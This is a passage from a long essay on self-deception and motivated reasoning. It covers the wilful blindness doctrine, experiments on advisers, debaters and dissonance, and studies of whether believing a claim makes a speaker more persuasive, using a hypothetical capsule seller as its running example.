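Courts have since developed Herschell's point about shut eyes into the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the test the United States Supreme Court set out in 2011, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and must take deliberate steps to avoid finding out. In that case, a Hong Kong company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for American patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The lawyer missed the competitor's patent, and the court held that the company had been wilfully blind.

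A seller who thinks her capsules probably don't work and cancels a trial to avoid proof would meet this test. A genuine believer could hardly meet it, because if she thinks the capsules are more likely than not to work, which is Mele's standard for belief, she can't also think it highly probable that they fail. The doctrine therefore covers a seller who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, but not one who has seen the evidence and explained it away. As a result, a seller who has partly deceived herself would be safer in court if she fully deceived herself.

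The rule also gives sellers a reason not to investigate. Suppose a seller earns $100,000 a year and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that her capsules don't work. A trial costs $20,000. If it succeeds, the publicity brings her another $30,000 this year, and if it fails, she is honest enough to close the business. She can expect to make $58,000 with the trial (60 per cent of $130,000, minus the cost) and $100,000 without it, so she is better off not knowing. Unless someone can prove that this was her reason for skipping the trial, she can excuse herself by saying, truthfully, that trials are expensive.

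*The Jurisprudence of Unconscious Intent*, a law article that draws on Freud, recommends a much more radical change. It treats intention as an "unprofitable phantasm" and argues that the law should stop relying on it and hold people liable for what their unconscious minds intend. This would remove the advantage of complete self-deception, but courts already struggle to prove what people consciously intended. Both the liberals and the conservatives in the study by Tetlock and colleagues would probably object, since they opposed punishing individuals for biases they didn't know they had.

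### Whether people are responsible for deceiving themselves

If self-deceivers can't help what they do, it would be unfair to judge them like liars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one attraction of the older theory is that it explains why we hold self-deceivers responsible, since it says they deceive themselves on purpose, as Clifford's shipowner did. Critics complain that accounts like Mele's make self-deceivers victims of their own wishes.

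The philosopher Neil Levy accepted much of this in 2004 and concluded that we should stop presuming self-deceivers are to blame. He argued that a person is responsible only if she realises the subject is morally important and has some doubt about her belief. The shipowner meets both conditions, but a seller who has never doubted her capsules does not meet the second.

Kevin Lynch has defended agentism, the view that self-deceivers reach their false beliefs through things they do intentionally. The seller who blamed the dose set out to find a problem with the trial and found one. Nobody forced her to look harder for faults in that result than in her customers' letters. But she would say she was trying to find the truth, and philosophers still disagree about whether someone who thinks this is fully the author of her own deception.

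In 2012 Mele added two conditions to the four he had earlier said were together enough for self-deception. The person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that she is wrong, and she mistakenly believes that she reached her view by careful reasoning. Mele added them to answer other critics, but the first also includes the doubt that Levy requires. A seller who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her capsules fail knows enough to see that she should check, and anyone who sells remedies to people in pain knows that it matters whether they work, so she is responsible for not checking even if she can't control what she believes.

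It is harder to blame someone who has no doubts left. Clifford would look back to when she still had them and hold her responsible for how she got rid of them. That works for the seller who saw a failed trial, but less well for a woman who grew up in a family that sold the capsules and never heard anyone question them. She may have formed her belief just as badly, but she never had an easy chance to do better.

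Davis defends blame on the more practical ground that motivated reasoning responds to incentives and simple mistakes don't. This fits Mele's example of the chocolate lover, who examines the evidence more carefully once a mistake would damage his reputation. If sellers expected people to blame them for sincere but careless claims, more of them might check those claims before they had customers and savings to lose. Blame may work badly after that, because the seller has a stronger motive to defend her belief and may react as Alexander said he would, by becoming angry and refusing to listen.

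## How an incentive turns into a sincere belief

Fear of blame will make a seller check her claims only if what she stands to lose affects what she believes. It might affect only what she says, as happened with the Fox hosts. If money only ever changed what people say, almost everyone who profited from a false claim would either be lying or have believed it before the money arrived. Experiments show that incentives can also change what people believe, though the changes are often small and some incentives have no effect on belief.

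### How a wish steers reasoning

In the 1970s many psychologists doubted that wishes affect reasoning at all. Suppose a student who usually does well fails an exam and decides it was unfair. She may be protecting her pride, but she may also be reasoning sensibly, because her record gives her grounds to suspect the exam. Critics pointed out that they could explain every experiment on the subject in this second way.

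Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the research, including her own caffeine experiment, and concluded that explanations that leave out motivation could not account for all of it. She proposed that a wish affects belief indirectly, by influencing the ordinary steps people use to reach any conclusion, such as recalling facts and choosing which rules to apply. Those steps then lead to the conclusion they wanted.

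An incentive may start to influence belief just by prompting a question. Kunda suggests that someone who wants a claim to be true asks herself whether it is, and people who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. In an experiment by Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor, volunteers read a long account of a person's behaviour and several days later judged whether that person would suit a particular job. They recalled more outgoing behaviour if the job needed an extravert and more reserved behaviour if it needed an introvert, though they had no reason to prefer either answer. A capsule seller who asks herself whether her capsules work will likewise think first of the customers whose knees improved.

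Wishes also affect what people remember about themselves. Kunda and two colleagues persuaded some students that introversion was the more desirable trait and others that extraversion was. The first group then recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives than the second group, and recalled them sooner. In another study, people who had heard that toothbrushing was bad for their health reported brushing less often in the past than people who had heard it was good.

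People can be just as selective about rules of inference. Psychologists often use a problem about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness says the taxi was green. Suppose the witness is right 80 per cent of the time, but only 15 per cent of taxis are green and the rest are blue. In 100 accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 green taxis and mistake 17 blue ones for green, so the chance that the taxi really was green is 12 in 29, or 41 per cent. Most people ignore how rare green taxis are, but volunteers asked to answer as the green company's lawyer took this into account. Kunda notes that the "lawyers" may simply have thought harder, in which case the motive improved their reasoning.

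The seller who blamed the dose applied a reasonable rule, that a trial should use an adequate dose, to a trial she didn't like. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side criticized the unwelcome study for its small sample or missing controls and was less critical of the other study. After reading the same mixed evidence, the two sides were further apart than before.

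The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued that wishes influence reasoning mainly by affecting when people stop thinking. In his view, people with different wishes reason in much the same way but stop at different points. Kunda accepted that this happens but thought that wishes also change which facts and rules people consider along the way.

### What people cannot talk themselves into

Williams's rationalization markets depend on a limit that Kunda described. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a justification "that would persuade a dispassionate observer", and she has to give up the conclusion if she can't.

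The capital punishment study contains some evidence for this limit. Before participants saw a list of possible criticisms of the research, reading a single study moved all of them towards its conclusion, including those who disliked it. They rejected unwelcome research only once they had criticisms to make of it. Kunda and a colleague found something similar when they gave people a detailed report on caffeine and disease. Those with a reason to disbelieve it rated its methods as weaker than other readers did, but they still rated the strong parts above the weak ones.

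Sports fans do something similar. They lose some faith in their team after an ordinary loss, but if a fluke caused the loss, they still expect the team to win a rematch.

The seller could plausibly blame the dose for one failed trial. Six failed trials at six different doses would have been much harder to explain away. But the dispassionate observer she imagines knows only the facts and rules that came to her mind. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe how people don't notice that, with different interests, they might have justified the opposite conclusion just as easily.

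Having to answer to a real observer reduces bias more than imagining one, as long as people know about the observer before they see the evidence. Philip Tetlock asked volunteers to judge a suspect's guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify their verdict relied less on whichever evidence they happened to read first. Telling people after they had read the evidence, but before they gave a verdict, made no difference. They had already taken the evidence in carelessly and could not easily correct for that.

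Kunda called the case for biased memory search "by no means ironclad", because nobody can directly observe which memories a person consults. The experiments support her broader claim, that people's wishes bias their conclusions within limits, better than they support any particular explanation of how this happens.

### Twenty studies and no lies

Small biases in handling evidence can add up to near certainty. Suppose a seller starts with even odds that her capsules work, and there are 20 independent studies of them. Ten are favourable, and each of these doubles the odds that the capsules work. The other ten are unfavourable, and each halves the odds. If she weighs them all fairly, she will still be at 50 per cent.

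The seller wants the capsules to work, so she reads the ten unfavourable studies closely and finds real flaws in five of them. One lost touch with a third of its patients, for example, and another used a low dose. She discards those five, which leaves ten favourable studies and five unfavourable ones. If she started at even odds and each study changes the odds by a factor of two, the odds that the capsules work are now 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and she is 97 per cent confident. If she had looked as hard at the favourable studies and discarded five of those too, she would be back at 50 per cent.

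She then writes a brochure and, like the reporter who mentioned only the heads, includes only the ten favourable studies. A customer who takes these to be all the evidence will put the odds at 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and be 99.9 per cent sure that the capsules work. The seller has not lied, because every study is real and she has reported each result accurately. Whether the brochure is honest depends on what she thinks of the five unfavourable studies that she did not discard. She is knowingly misleading her customers if she knows that those studies matter, but not if she has come to think of them as oddities that would only confuse people.

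She can also mislead herself by stopping early, even if she discards nothing. Suppose she reads the 20 studies in random order and stops as soon as the favourable ones are two ahead, which puts the odds at 4 to 1 and her confidence at 80 per cent. She has about a 68 per cent chance of reaching that point before she runs out of studies. Anyone who read only the same studies and weighed them correctly, as she did, would agree with her. If she had read all 20, her confidence would have returned to 50 per cent.

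Real studies vary in strength, and several may share a flaw, so the numbers would be less tidy. But the same thing happens wherever people choose which facts to check or mention. One of Scott Alexander's examples in *The Media Very Rarely Lies* (2022) is an article on Infowars, Alex Jones's website, which claimed that Covid vaccines had caused an alarming number of miscarriages and stillbirths. The article relied on real reports from a government database, but it did not make clear that anyone can submit a report, or that many pregnancies end in miscarriage without any vaccine.

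Alexander gives examples rather than a count to support his view that such outlets seldom make things up, and the Dominion broadcasts show that outright falsehoods do get on air. Still, if he is right about most cases, people who mislead the public seldom have to choose between telling a lie and giving up the story, which makes it easier for them to stay sincere.

In 2016 Brian Wansink, a Cornell University professor famous for his studies of eating habits, publicly described his own selective analysis in a blog post praising a visiting doctoral student. He had given her data from a study at an Italian buffet that had failed to support its original hypothesis, and told her there must be something in it worth salvaging. She analysed the data repeatedly until she had results to publish. He meant the story as career advice about hard work.

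Other scientists saw this as a confession. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. If a researcher runs 20 independent comparisons on data with no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Critics found about 150 inconsistencies in four of the papers. In 2018 Cornell concluded that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and he resigned. Journals retracted more than a dozen of his papers. He denied fraud or intentional misreporting.

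The blog post is good evidence that he sincerely believed in the method, because someone who thought he was cheating would be unlikely to recommend it to students under his own name. It is weaker evidence about the misreporting Cornell later found, which he did not describe in the post.

### When advisers learn about their commission

Most of Kunda's evidence concerned health, politics or pride. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) tested how a commission affects people's judgement. Participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose, and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they looked at the investments, while others learned about it after judging both, just before giving their advice.

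When they made their recommendations, all the advisers knew the same facts and could earn the same money. An adviser willing to lie for the commission would recommend the investment that paid it whichever group she was in. One who wanted the money but didn't want to lie would first have to convince herself that this investment was the better choice, which is easier before she has formed an opinion.

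The researchers used three pairs of investments. With the first pair, over 60 per cent of the advisers who learned about the commission early recommended the investment that paid it, compared with 33 per cent of those who learned late. The figures were 53 and 25 per cent with the second pair, and about 30 per cent in both groups with the third.

Lying doesn't easily explain the results for the first two pairs, since both groups had the same temptation to lie. Roughly half of the early group's recommendations for the commissioned investment depended on when the advisers learned about the commission. Kunda's limit probably explains the third pair. Learning early helps an adviser only if she can find a respectable reason to prefer the commissioned investment, as she might if it paid less but was safer. If she can't, most of those who recommend it will be advisers willing to do so without such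 a reason.

Of the advisers who learned about the commission late, some of the 33 per cent who recommended the commissioned investment presumably preferred it anyway, and others may have recommended it against their own judgement. The same payment can lead one adviser to believe sincerely in a recommendation and another to lie.

Recommendations are only indirect evidence of belief. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which compares several such experiments, reports a more direct measure for *Bribing the Self*, from 900 people recruited online. Advisers who learned about the commission early were about 34 percentage points more likely to believe that the client would prefer the investment that paid it. The researchers did not pay them for accurate answers, though, so some may have been defending their own advice.

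The investments advisers choose for themselves are better evidence of what they believe, because they lose money if they choose badly. In a similar experiment by Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche, a commission for recommending one investment made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. An adviser who was merely lying to clients would have had no reason to do that. Only 99 people took part, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

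### Debaters who argue for random sides

An advocate has to think of arguments, present them to other people and answer objections, and this work may change her own mind. Psychologists call this self-persuasion. It is hard to study outside the laboratory because people usually choose to argue for things they already believe.

Debating tournaments solve this problem by randomly assigning debaters to argue for or against each motion. For a study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022, Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, in Munich, Rotterdam, Amsterdam and London, the last two online. The debaters argued about 19 motions, on subjects such as geoengineering and breaking up technology companies. They learned the motion and their side 15 minutes before each debate and could not do research.

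The researchers questioned the debaters at the start of the tournament, after the 15 minutes of preparation and after the debate. They asked how likely certain factual claims that would help one side were to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area did Britain more harm than good. The researchers also asked how likely the side proposing the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms, and had debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

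At the start of the tournament, the future proposers and opponents of each motion held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, proposers rated facts that favoured the motion about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the proposing side would win in other rooms. The two groups divided the money between charities in much the same way before the debate and only slightly differently after it.

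After an hour of hearing the other side, the debaters were still about 5 points apart in their factual beliefs and about 8 points apart in their confidence. Neither gap differed reliably from the one before the debate. The debaters could list more arguments for the other side than before, so they had not ignored their opponents.

To discourage debaters from cheering for their own side, the researchers offered a prize for accurate answers. At the online tournaments, they randomly set the prize at €5 or €50. If the debaters were only pretending to believe their answers, the larger prize should have narrowed the gap. It made no difference to the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but that drop could be due to chance.

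However, small exaggerations barely reduced a debater's chance of winning the prize. That chance was 1 − (*R* − *r*)², where *r* is the probability she reported and *R* is 1 if the statement turned out to be true and 0 if it didn't. If she thought a statement 60 per cent likely and said so, she would expect to win 76 per cent of the time. Saying 67 per cent instead would lower that to about 75.5 per cent, which would cost her about 25 cents in expected winnings on a €50 prize. She could therefore show some loyalty to her side at almost no cost, so the tenfold prize is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears.

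A survey on the second day of the online tournaments is more convincing. By then the debaters had finished the preliminary rounds and had no side left to defend. The survey repeated factual questions from the start of the tournament, so anyone who wanted to look consistent had a reason to give the same answers again. The gap was still about 80 per cent of its size straight after the debates.

Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 per cent of the shift in confidence but only 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs. The rest must have other causes, such as debaters giving more weight to convenient facts. Debaters with more than the median years of experience shifted about half as much in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence.

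The effects were modest, with an average gap across the three measures of 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in the laboratory experiments the researchers reviewed. They suggest that the laboratory average may be larger because researchers choose topics that divide people easily and journals publish mostly the larger effects. A shift of a few points in 15 minutes will not turn many sceptics into believers. A professional advocate may spend years preparing arguments for one side, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the effect grows with repetition or soon levels off.

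Judges scored each speaker, so the researchers could also check whether belief helped. Debaters whose beliefs fitted their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the relationship was too weak for the researchers to be confident it was real. It appeared even with the beliefs debaters held at the start of the tournament, so some of any advantage may come from happening to be assigned a side they already agreed with. Finding good arguments may also both improve a debater's speech and convince her of her side.

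Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the data with different statistical methods, and the main results held up. When they controlled for debaters' initial beliefs, for instance, the gap in factual beliefs fell only from 7.2 points to 6.2. They could not repeat the analysis of speakers' scores because the original researchers had withheld those data to protect the debaters' identities.

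They were surprised to find that debaters who argued for a motion moved about 9 points towards it from the start of the tournament, while those who argued against it hardly moved. People may persuade themselves more easily of a claim than of its denial, or everyone may have drifted towards the motions for some other reason, which would add to the proposers' shift and cancel out the opponents'. At the online tournaments, the judges, who had no side to argue, also gave factual estimates, which fell between those of the two groups. This suggests that both sides had persuaded themselves to some extent.

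### Students who wrote against their own opinions

The older evidence that arguing changes minds comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they believe. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had volunteers do a boring task, then paid some of them to tell another person that it had been enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those who got $1 rated the task 1.35 on average, while those who got $20 rated it about 0. Volunteers who had told nobody it was enjoyable rated it −0.45. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, while people who had lied for $1 felt foolish until they decided that the task had been quite interesting.

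If this holds for grifters, a badly paid one is more likely to come to believe her own claims than a well-paid one. Later researchers varied whether people felt free to refuse the task, instead of how much they were paid. They reasoned that people who feel free to refuse can't say someone made them do it, so they should change their minds more. Kunda drew on hundreds of these experiments and called them the most extensive evidence that wishes bias reasoning.

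Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the effect with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect with only ten people in each group. In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, which they opposed, and believed that a university committee would read them. Researchers told some students that they were free to refuse and simply instructed others to write. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other topics that the university might look into.

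The students who heard that they could refuse did feel freer, but contrary to decades of published research, they did not change their minds any more than those who had simply received the instruction. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant strong support for the unpopular policy, the first group averaged 2.60 afterwards and the second 2.66.

Writing the arguments did make a difference. Students who wrote about something else averaged 2.14, about half a point lower than the other two groups. The simplest explanation is self-persuasion. The students spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and some of those reasons must have seemed better than they expected. Vaidis and colleagues mention this but do not rule out dissonance, since students who argued against their own opinions also reported feeling more conflicted. But the most conflicted of these students supported the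 policy least, the opposite of what we would expect if people changed their minds to relieve discomfort.

Nearly all the students still opposed the policy after writing one short essay supporting it. Their average rating was 2.6, well below the scale's midpoint of 5. This is evidence against any theory that saying something false is enough to make the speaker believe it. It doesn't settle whether low pay changes people's beliefs more than high pay, because the laboratories varied the students' freedom to refuse, not their pay.

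### Why good news is not enough

If people believed whatever they wanted to be true, they would trust good news too readily. The economist Michael Thaler tested this in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), using questions about topics like cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness.

His method separates the effect of a wish from that of an ordinary prior opinion. A participant first guesses a figure, such as a survival rate, so that she thinks the truth is equally likely to be higher or lower. She then gets a message saying either that the true figure is higher than her guess or that it is lower. The message comes from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong, and she has to judge which. Because she considered both messages equally likely to be true, the one she gets tells her nothing about its source. If she thinks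 "higher" is more likely to be true when higher means more survivors, something other than her prior opinion must be influencing her.

In earlier work with the same method, Thaler found that people trusted messages that suited their politics or flattered them about their own abilities. He found no bias for or against good news about the world, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics and self-image.

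Thaler's null result does not contradict the experiments with advisers and debaters. Believing that more cancer patients survive is pleasant, but it doesn't let a participant take a commission with a clear conscience or help her win an argument. People may bend their reasoning mainly when the belief lets them do something they would otherwise feel bad about, or spares them an unwelcome conclusion about themselves. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments compared the two kinds of motive directly. If it is right, the seller who blamed the dose has a stronger motive than the pleasure of thinking that arthritis is treatable. Believing that the capsules work lets her keep taking $40 from people in pain without thinking of herself as someone who cheats them.

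## Whether believing a claim makes a speaker more convincing

Trivers thought that a seller who has convinced herself that her capsules work will sell more of them than a liar with the same pitch. Talent can make a person both confident and impressive, so showing that confident people do well would not prove him right. To test his idea, an experimenter has to change only what speakers believe and measure whether listeners find them more convincing.

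### Confidence in a short interview

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, two of the economists who ran the debating study, published the most careful attempt to test this in 2019. In their first experiment, 288 people in a Munich laboratory joined anonymous groups of four and took a ten-minute intelligence test of 15 visual puzzles, without learning their results. The economists then told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, acting as employers, that they had done well on the test, but told the other half nothing about this.

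Next, everyone privately stated the chance that they had finished in the top two of their group. The economists gave them a financial reason to be accurate. The computer then drew a random percentage. If a participant had said 60 per cent and the draw was higher, she played a lottery with the drawn chance of winning €3. If the draw was lower, she won the €3 only if she was in the top two. Someone who thought her chance was 60 per cent but said 80 would, on a draw of 70, have a 60 per cent chance of winning instead of 70 per cent.

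Two people in each group of four could finish in the top two, so accurate estimates of their chances would have averaged about 50 per cent. Participants who knew nothing about the interviews averaged 57.8 per cent, and contestants averaged 62.0. That 4.2-point gap was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the economists excluded one participant who had answered 5 per cent. A second experiment with 400 people found a gap of 6.4 points, and the combined result from all 688 participants is very unlikely to be due to chance.

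As in the debating study, the payment for accuracy was a weaker incentive than it looks. If the computer's draws were evenly spread, a contestant who overstated her chances by 4.2 points would have lost about a quarter of a cent on average. But contestants also had little reason to pretend, because the instructions promised that no other participant would see these answers. In the second experiment, the economists looked for other motives and found no evidence that people inflated their beliefs to seem consistent or to feel less guilty about lying. McKay and colleagues had proposed the guilt motive as a rival to Trivers's explanation.

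To find out whether confidence helped in the interviews, the economists had to vary it at random. Each contestant saw the computer draw a black or red ball. If she had finished in the top two, the ball had a 75 per cent chance of being black; if she had not, it had a 75 per cent chance of being red. The colour was evidence of how well she had done, but it would mislead about one contestant in four, so two people who had done equally well could end up with different beliefs by luck. A contestant who got the wrong colour was honestly mistaken, like the seller who relied on a flawed trial.

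Each contestant then sat opposite four employers in turn and told each one, in a single sentence, her chance of being in the top two. She could name any number. The employer had a few seconds to study her face and then rated her chances from 0 to 100, with a cash prize for judging well.

Contestants who had seen a black ball got ratings about 5.7 points higher than equally successful contestants who had seen a red one. The economists estimate that each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's rating by 0.32 points. When they controlled for the number the contestant had named, the estimate fell only to 0.29. Some less confident contestants presumably named the same high number, but employers still rated them lower, probably because something in their voices or faces revealed their doubt. This is the best evidence that Trivers was right.

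The advantage was small, though. Expecting an interview raised contestants' confidence by 4.2 to 6.4 points. Each point of confidence added 0.32 points to a contestant's rating, so this increase would gain her between one and two points out of 100.

The estimate also comes from only 96 contestants. In the other third of the sessions, the employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Trivers's theory predicts that belief helps more against trained listeners, because they are harder to fool. In these sessions, more confident contestants got no higher ratings, while contestants who had actually done well did. But very few of these contestants happened to see a misleading ball, so the economists could not separate confidence from ability, and they warn that the data are difficult to interpret.

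Speakers can also produce some signs of confidence on purpose. *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019) reports four experiments in which people trying to persuade changed their pitch and volume in ways that swayed listeners. The contestants in Munich had one sentence and no training, whereas a con artist who has practised for years may sound as confident as someone who believes the claim.

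### Speakers who choose their own evidence

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, tried to trace the whole process Trivers had described, in which a reward biases people's search for evidence, the biased search shapes what they believe, and the belief helps them persuade others. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, they asked 306 people online to write persuasive speeches about a fictional man named Mark, with a bonus for effective ones. They told some writers to make Mark likable, some to make him unlikable, and the rest to convey whatever impression they formed.

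The writers watched a series of short videos about Mark and could stop at any break. For some of them, the videos began with Mark recycling and returning a wallet, and later showed him catcalling and punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first. Writers assigned to make Mark likable stopped sooner if the good behaviour came first. They also liked him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. Writers assigned to make him unlikable showed the opposite pattern.

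The researchers randomly assigned each writer's goal and the order of the videos, but not what she believed. A writer who stopped watching after the wallet video had a simpler story to tell as well as a higher opinion of Mark, and the simpler story may be why her speech was more persuasive. The speeches were also written, so audiences could not notice a liar's hesitation. If belief helped these writers, it did so by helping them choose better words, which a skilled liar might also choose.

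In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke, von Hippel and colleagues (2019) let people gather evidence about themselves. They gave 600 Americans an online general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores, with a prize for accuracy. The other half did these tasks in the opposite order. Nobody knew what the second task would be until they reached it.

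The two groups did equally well, with just under 24 right answers on average. People who wrote the essay first thought they had got 23.2 right, and people who made the estimate first thought they had got 22.5. Both groups underestimated their scores, but having to persuade someone made the underestimate slightly smaller. Both also overestimated their rank. The essay-first group thought they had beaten 73 per cent of the other participants, and the estimate-first group 70 per cent.

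Some participants could pick ten of their own answers to check. Those about to write an essay picked answers that turned out to be right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those about to make an estimate. The essay writers' picks were a fair sample, because they had also answered 80 per cent of the whole test correctly. Those making an estimate were trying to be accurate and had picked unusually hard questions, which is sensible for anyone who wants to settle the answers they are unsure of. When the team repeated this part in a laboratory with 100 Australian students, the essay writers picked answers that made them look about 12 percentage points better than they were.

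The evidence that this convinced the reviewers is weaker. Online, reviewers guessed that the essay-first group had got 22.4 answers right and the estimate-first group 21.8, but they did not find the essay-first group's essays more convincing. In the laboratory, the gap was about one answer, which could be due to chance. Among writers in both studies who had chosen their own feedback, the researchers estimated that reviewers' guesses rose by about 0.6 of an answer for each extra answer a writer believed she had got right.

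That estimate assumes that the order of the tasks influenced reviewers only by changing what the writers believed, which the researchers admit is a restrictive assumption. A writer who has just honestly estimated her score may feel awkward about writing a boastful essay, whatever she believes. Soldà and colleagues reported in their working paper that confidence made people more persuasive, but in the published version they describe the same result as "suggestive evidence".

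### Forty viewers in a thousand

The contestants and essay writers were describing their own ability, whereas Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, used news stories. They had 100 students in San Diego each record two 30-second videos. In one, the student described a real *New York Times* story whose headline and picture were on a screen. In the other, the screen was blank and she had to make a story up. She could earn $10 for each video if a viewer believed it. The researchers then showed 20 of the videos to each of 193 people online, who could earn money by judging correctly which were true.

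The students expected viewers to believe 67 per cent of the true videos and 51 per cent of the false ones. Viewers actually believed 56 and 52 per cent, respectively. On average, the students were about right on how convincing their lies would be but overestimated how convincing they would be when they told the truth.

Out of 1,000 viewers, then, a truthful speaker would convince 560 and a liar 520. The students expected a gap of 160 viewers, but the real gap was 40. If everyone who believed a seller bought one $40 bottle of capsules, the truthful seller would take in $1,600 (about 8 per cent) more than the liar. The liar could make up the difference with another 77 viewers, which is not hard for anyone with a large following.

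Unlike the truthful students, a self-deceived seller says something false. But the viewers had little to go on except how the speaker looked and sounded and whether her story seemed plausible, so sincerity should help the seller about as much as it helped the students. It might help her less, because the truthful students also had a real story in front of them, while the liars had to invent one on the spot. An experienced liar would not have to do that.

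Four points is close to the gain in Munich, although the two experiments measured different things. The black ball raised contestants' confidence by roughly 18 points (5.7 divided by 0.32), but employers rated them fewer than six points higher.

Expecting lies to fail seems to keep some people honest. In another experiment, 276 students chose whether to record a true video or a false one. When either video paid $10 if a viewer believed it, 94 per cent chose the truth. When a believed lie paid $20 and a believed truth $10, 67 per cent chose the truth. When the lie paid $20 and the truth $10 whether or not anyone believed the video, only 18 per cent chose the truth. Dislike of lying was therefore not enough to stop many students from lying once they no longer had to be convincing.

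The students who stayed honest gave up a good deal of money. At the rates viewers actually believed the videos, a lie would have earned $10.40 on average and the truth $5.60. Even at the rates the students expected, a lie would have earned $10.20 and the truth $6.70. The researchers therefore think that, besides overestimating how often viewers would believe the truth, the students must have had some distaste for lying and a preference for the safer bet.

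The same mistake could affect who becomes a grifter. If people who doubt a claim wrongly think they could never sell it, many will not try. Believers would then make up a larger share of the sellers even if belief hardly helped them sell.

### Arguing for an opinion one does not hold

Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, ran a study closer to public advocacy. They asked 75 adults for their opinions on issues such as nuclear power and animal testing, then seated them in circles of five. The participants took turns speaking for 20 to 30 seconds and had to give their real opinion on some turns and the opposite on others. The most convincing speakers could win £50.

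On the kind of subject that political commentators discuss, listeners correctly judged whether a speaker was sincere 51.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The reported averages imply that listeners took sincere speakers to be sincere about 54 per cent of the time, and insincere speakers about 51 per cent of the time.

The researchers also gave everyone a questionnaire that measures a general tendency towards self-deception. Listeners found high scorers less credible, whether or not they were lying, and high scorers felt less confident than other people when they lied. This does not fit Trivers's theory, which would lead us to expect high scorers to be better liars. People who considered lying more acceptable told lies that were harder to distinguish from their true statements.

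None of this is strong evidence against Trivers. The high scorers knew which of their opinions were false, so they had not deceived themselves about the claims they were making. Only two of the 20 comparisons between personality and performance showed a link, about one more than chance would produce. The researchers found no advantage for people who scored high on Machiavellianism, and they cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found none either. Konnikova's example of convincing Machiavellian liars may therefore be an exception.

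### Weeks and years of acquaintance

False confidence might impress people at first but persuade them less once they know the speaker better. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, tested this with 73 first-year students at two London universities. After their first tutorial, when hardly any had known one another for more than three weeks, the students privately predicted their own and their classmates' grades for the next assignment, earning £1 for each correct prediction.

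Classmates tended to overrate students who overrated themselves and underrate those who underrated themselves. Controlling for students' actual results, the correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for rank in the group. It persisted six weeks later, at 0.40 for grades and 0.47 for rank.

This result has a simpler explanation. Suppose a capable student has a bad week and gets a poor mark. She and the classmates who had heard her speak in the tutorial all expected her to do well. In the data she looks self-deceived and they look deceived, although they had all judged her ability correctly. A single assignment is a noisy measure of ability, so cases like this could account for much of the correlation. The study did not assign confidence at random, so its data can't show how much.

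A longer study by von Hippel and others followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. According to Scientific American, boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, while boys who overrated their intelligence did not. This doesn't show that the more popular boys were more convincing, since classmates can like a boy without believing his claims.

### Claims that listeners can check

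Most of these experiments test whether confidence helps people sell themselves, which is probably where it helps most. An employer in Munich could learn about a contestant only from the contestant. She had taken the test and seen the ball, so her confidence was real evidence, and the employer was right to give it some weight. A seller's confidence in her capsules is weaker evidence, because customers can look up trials, ask a doctor or read complaints. But customers may still give it a lot of weight if they think the seller has seen more research than they have.

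The experiments are also short, and a small advantage might grow with repetition. Suppose a customer must believe the seller in five separate conversations before she signs up for a year's supply, and the odds each time are the same as in the news videos. Of 1,000 customers, a sincere seller would sign up 55 and a liar 38, an advantage of about 45 per cent. But if customers make up their minds in the first conversation and then stop thinking about it, as Levine's theory suggests many do, the advantage stays at 8 per cent.

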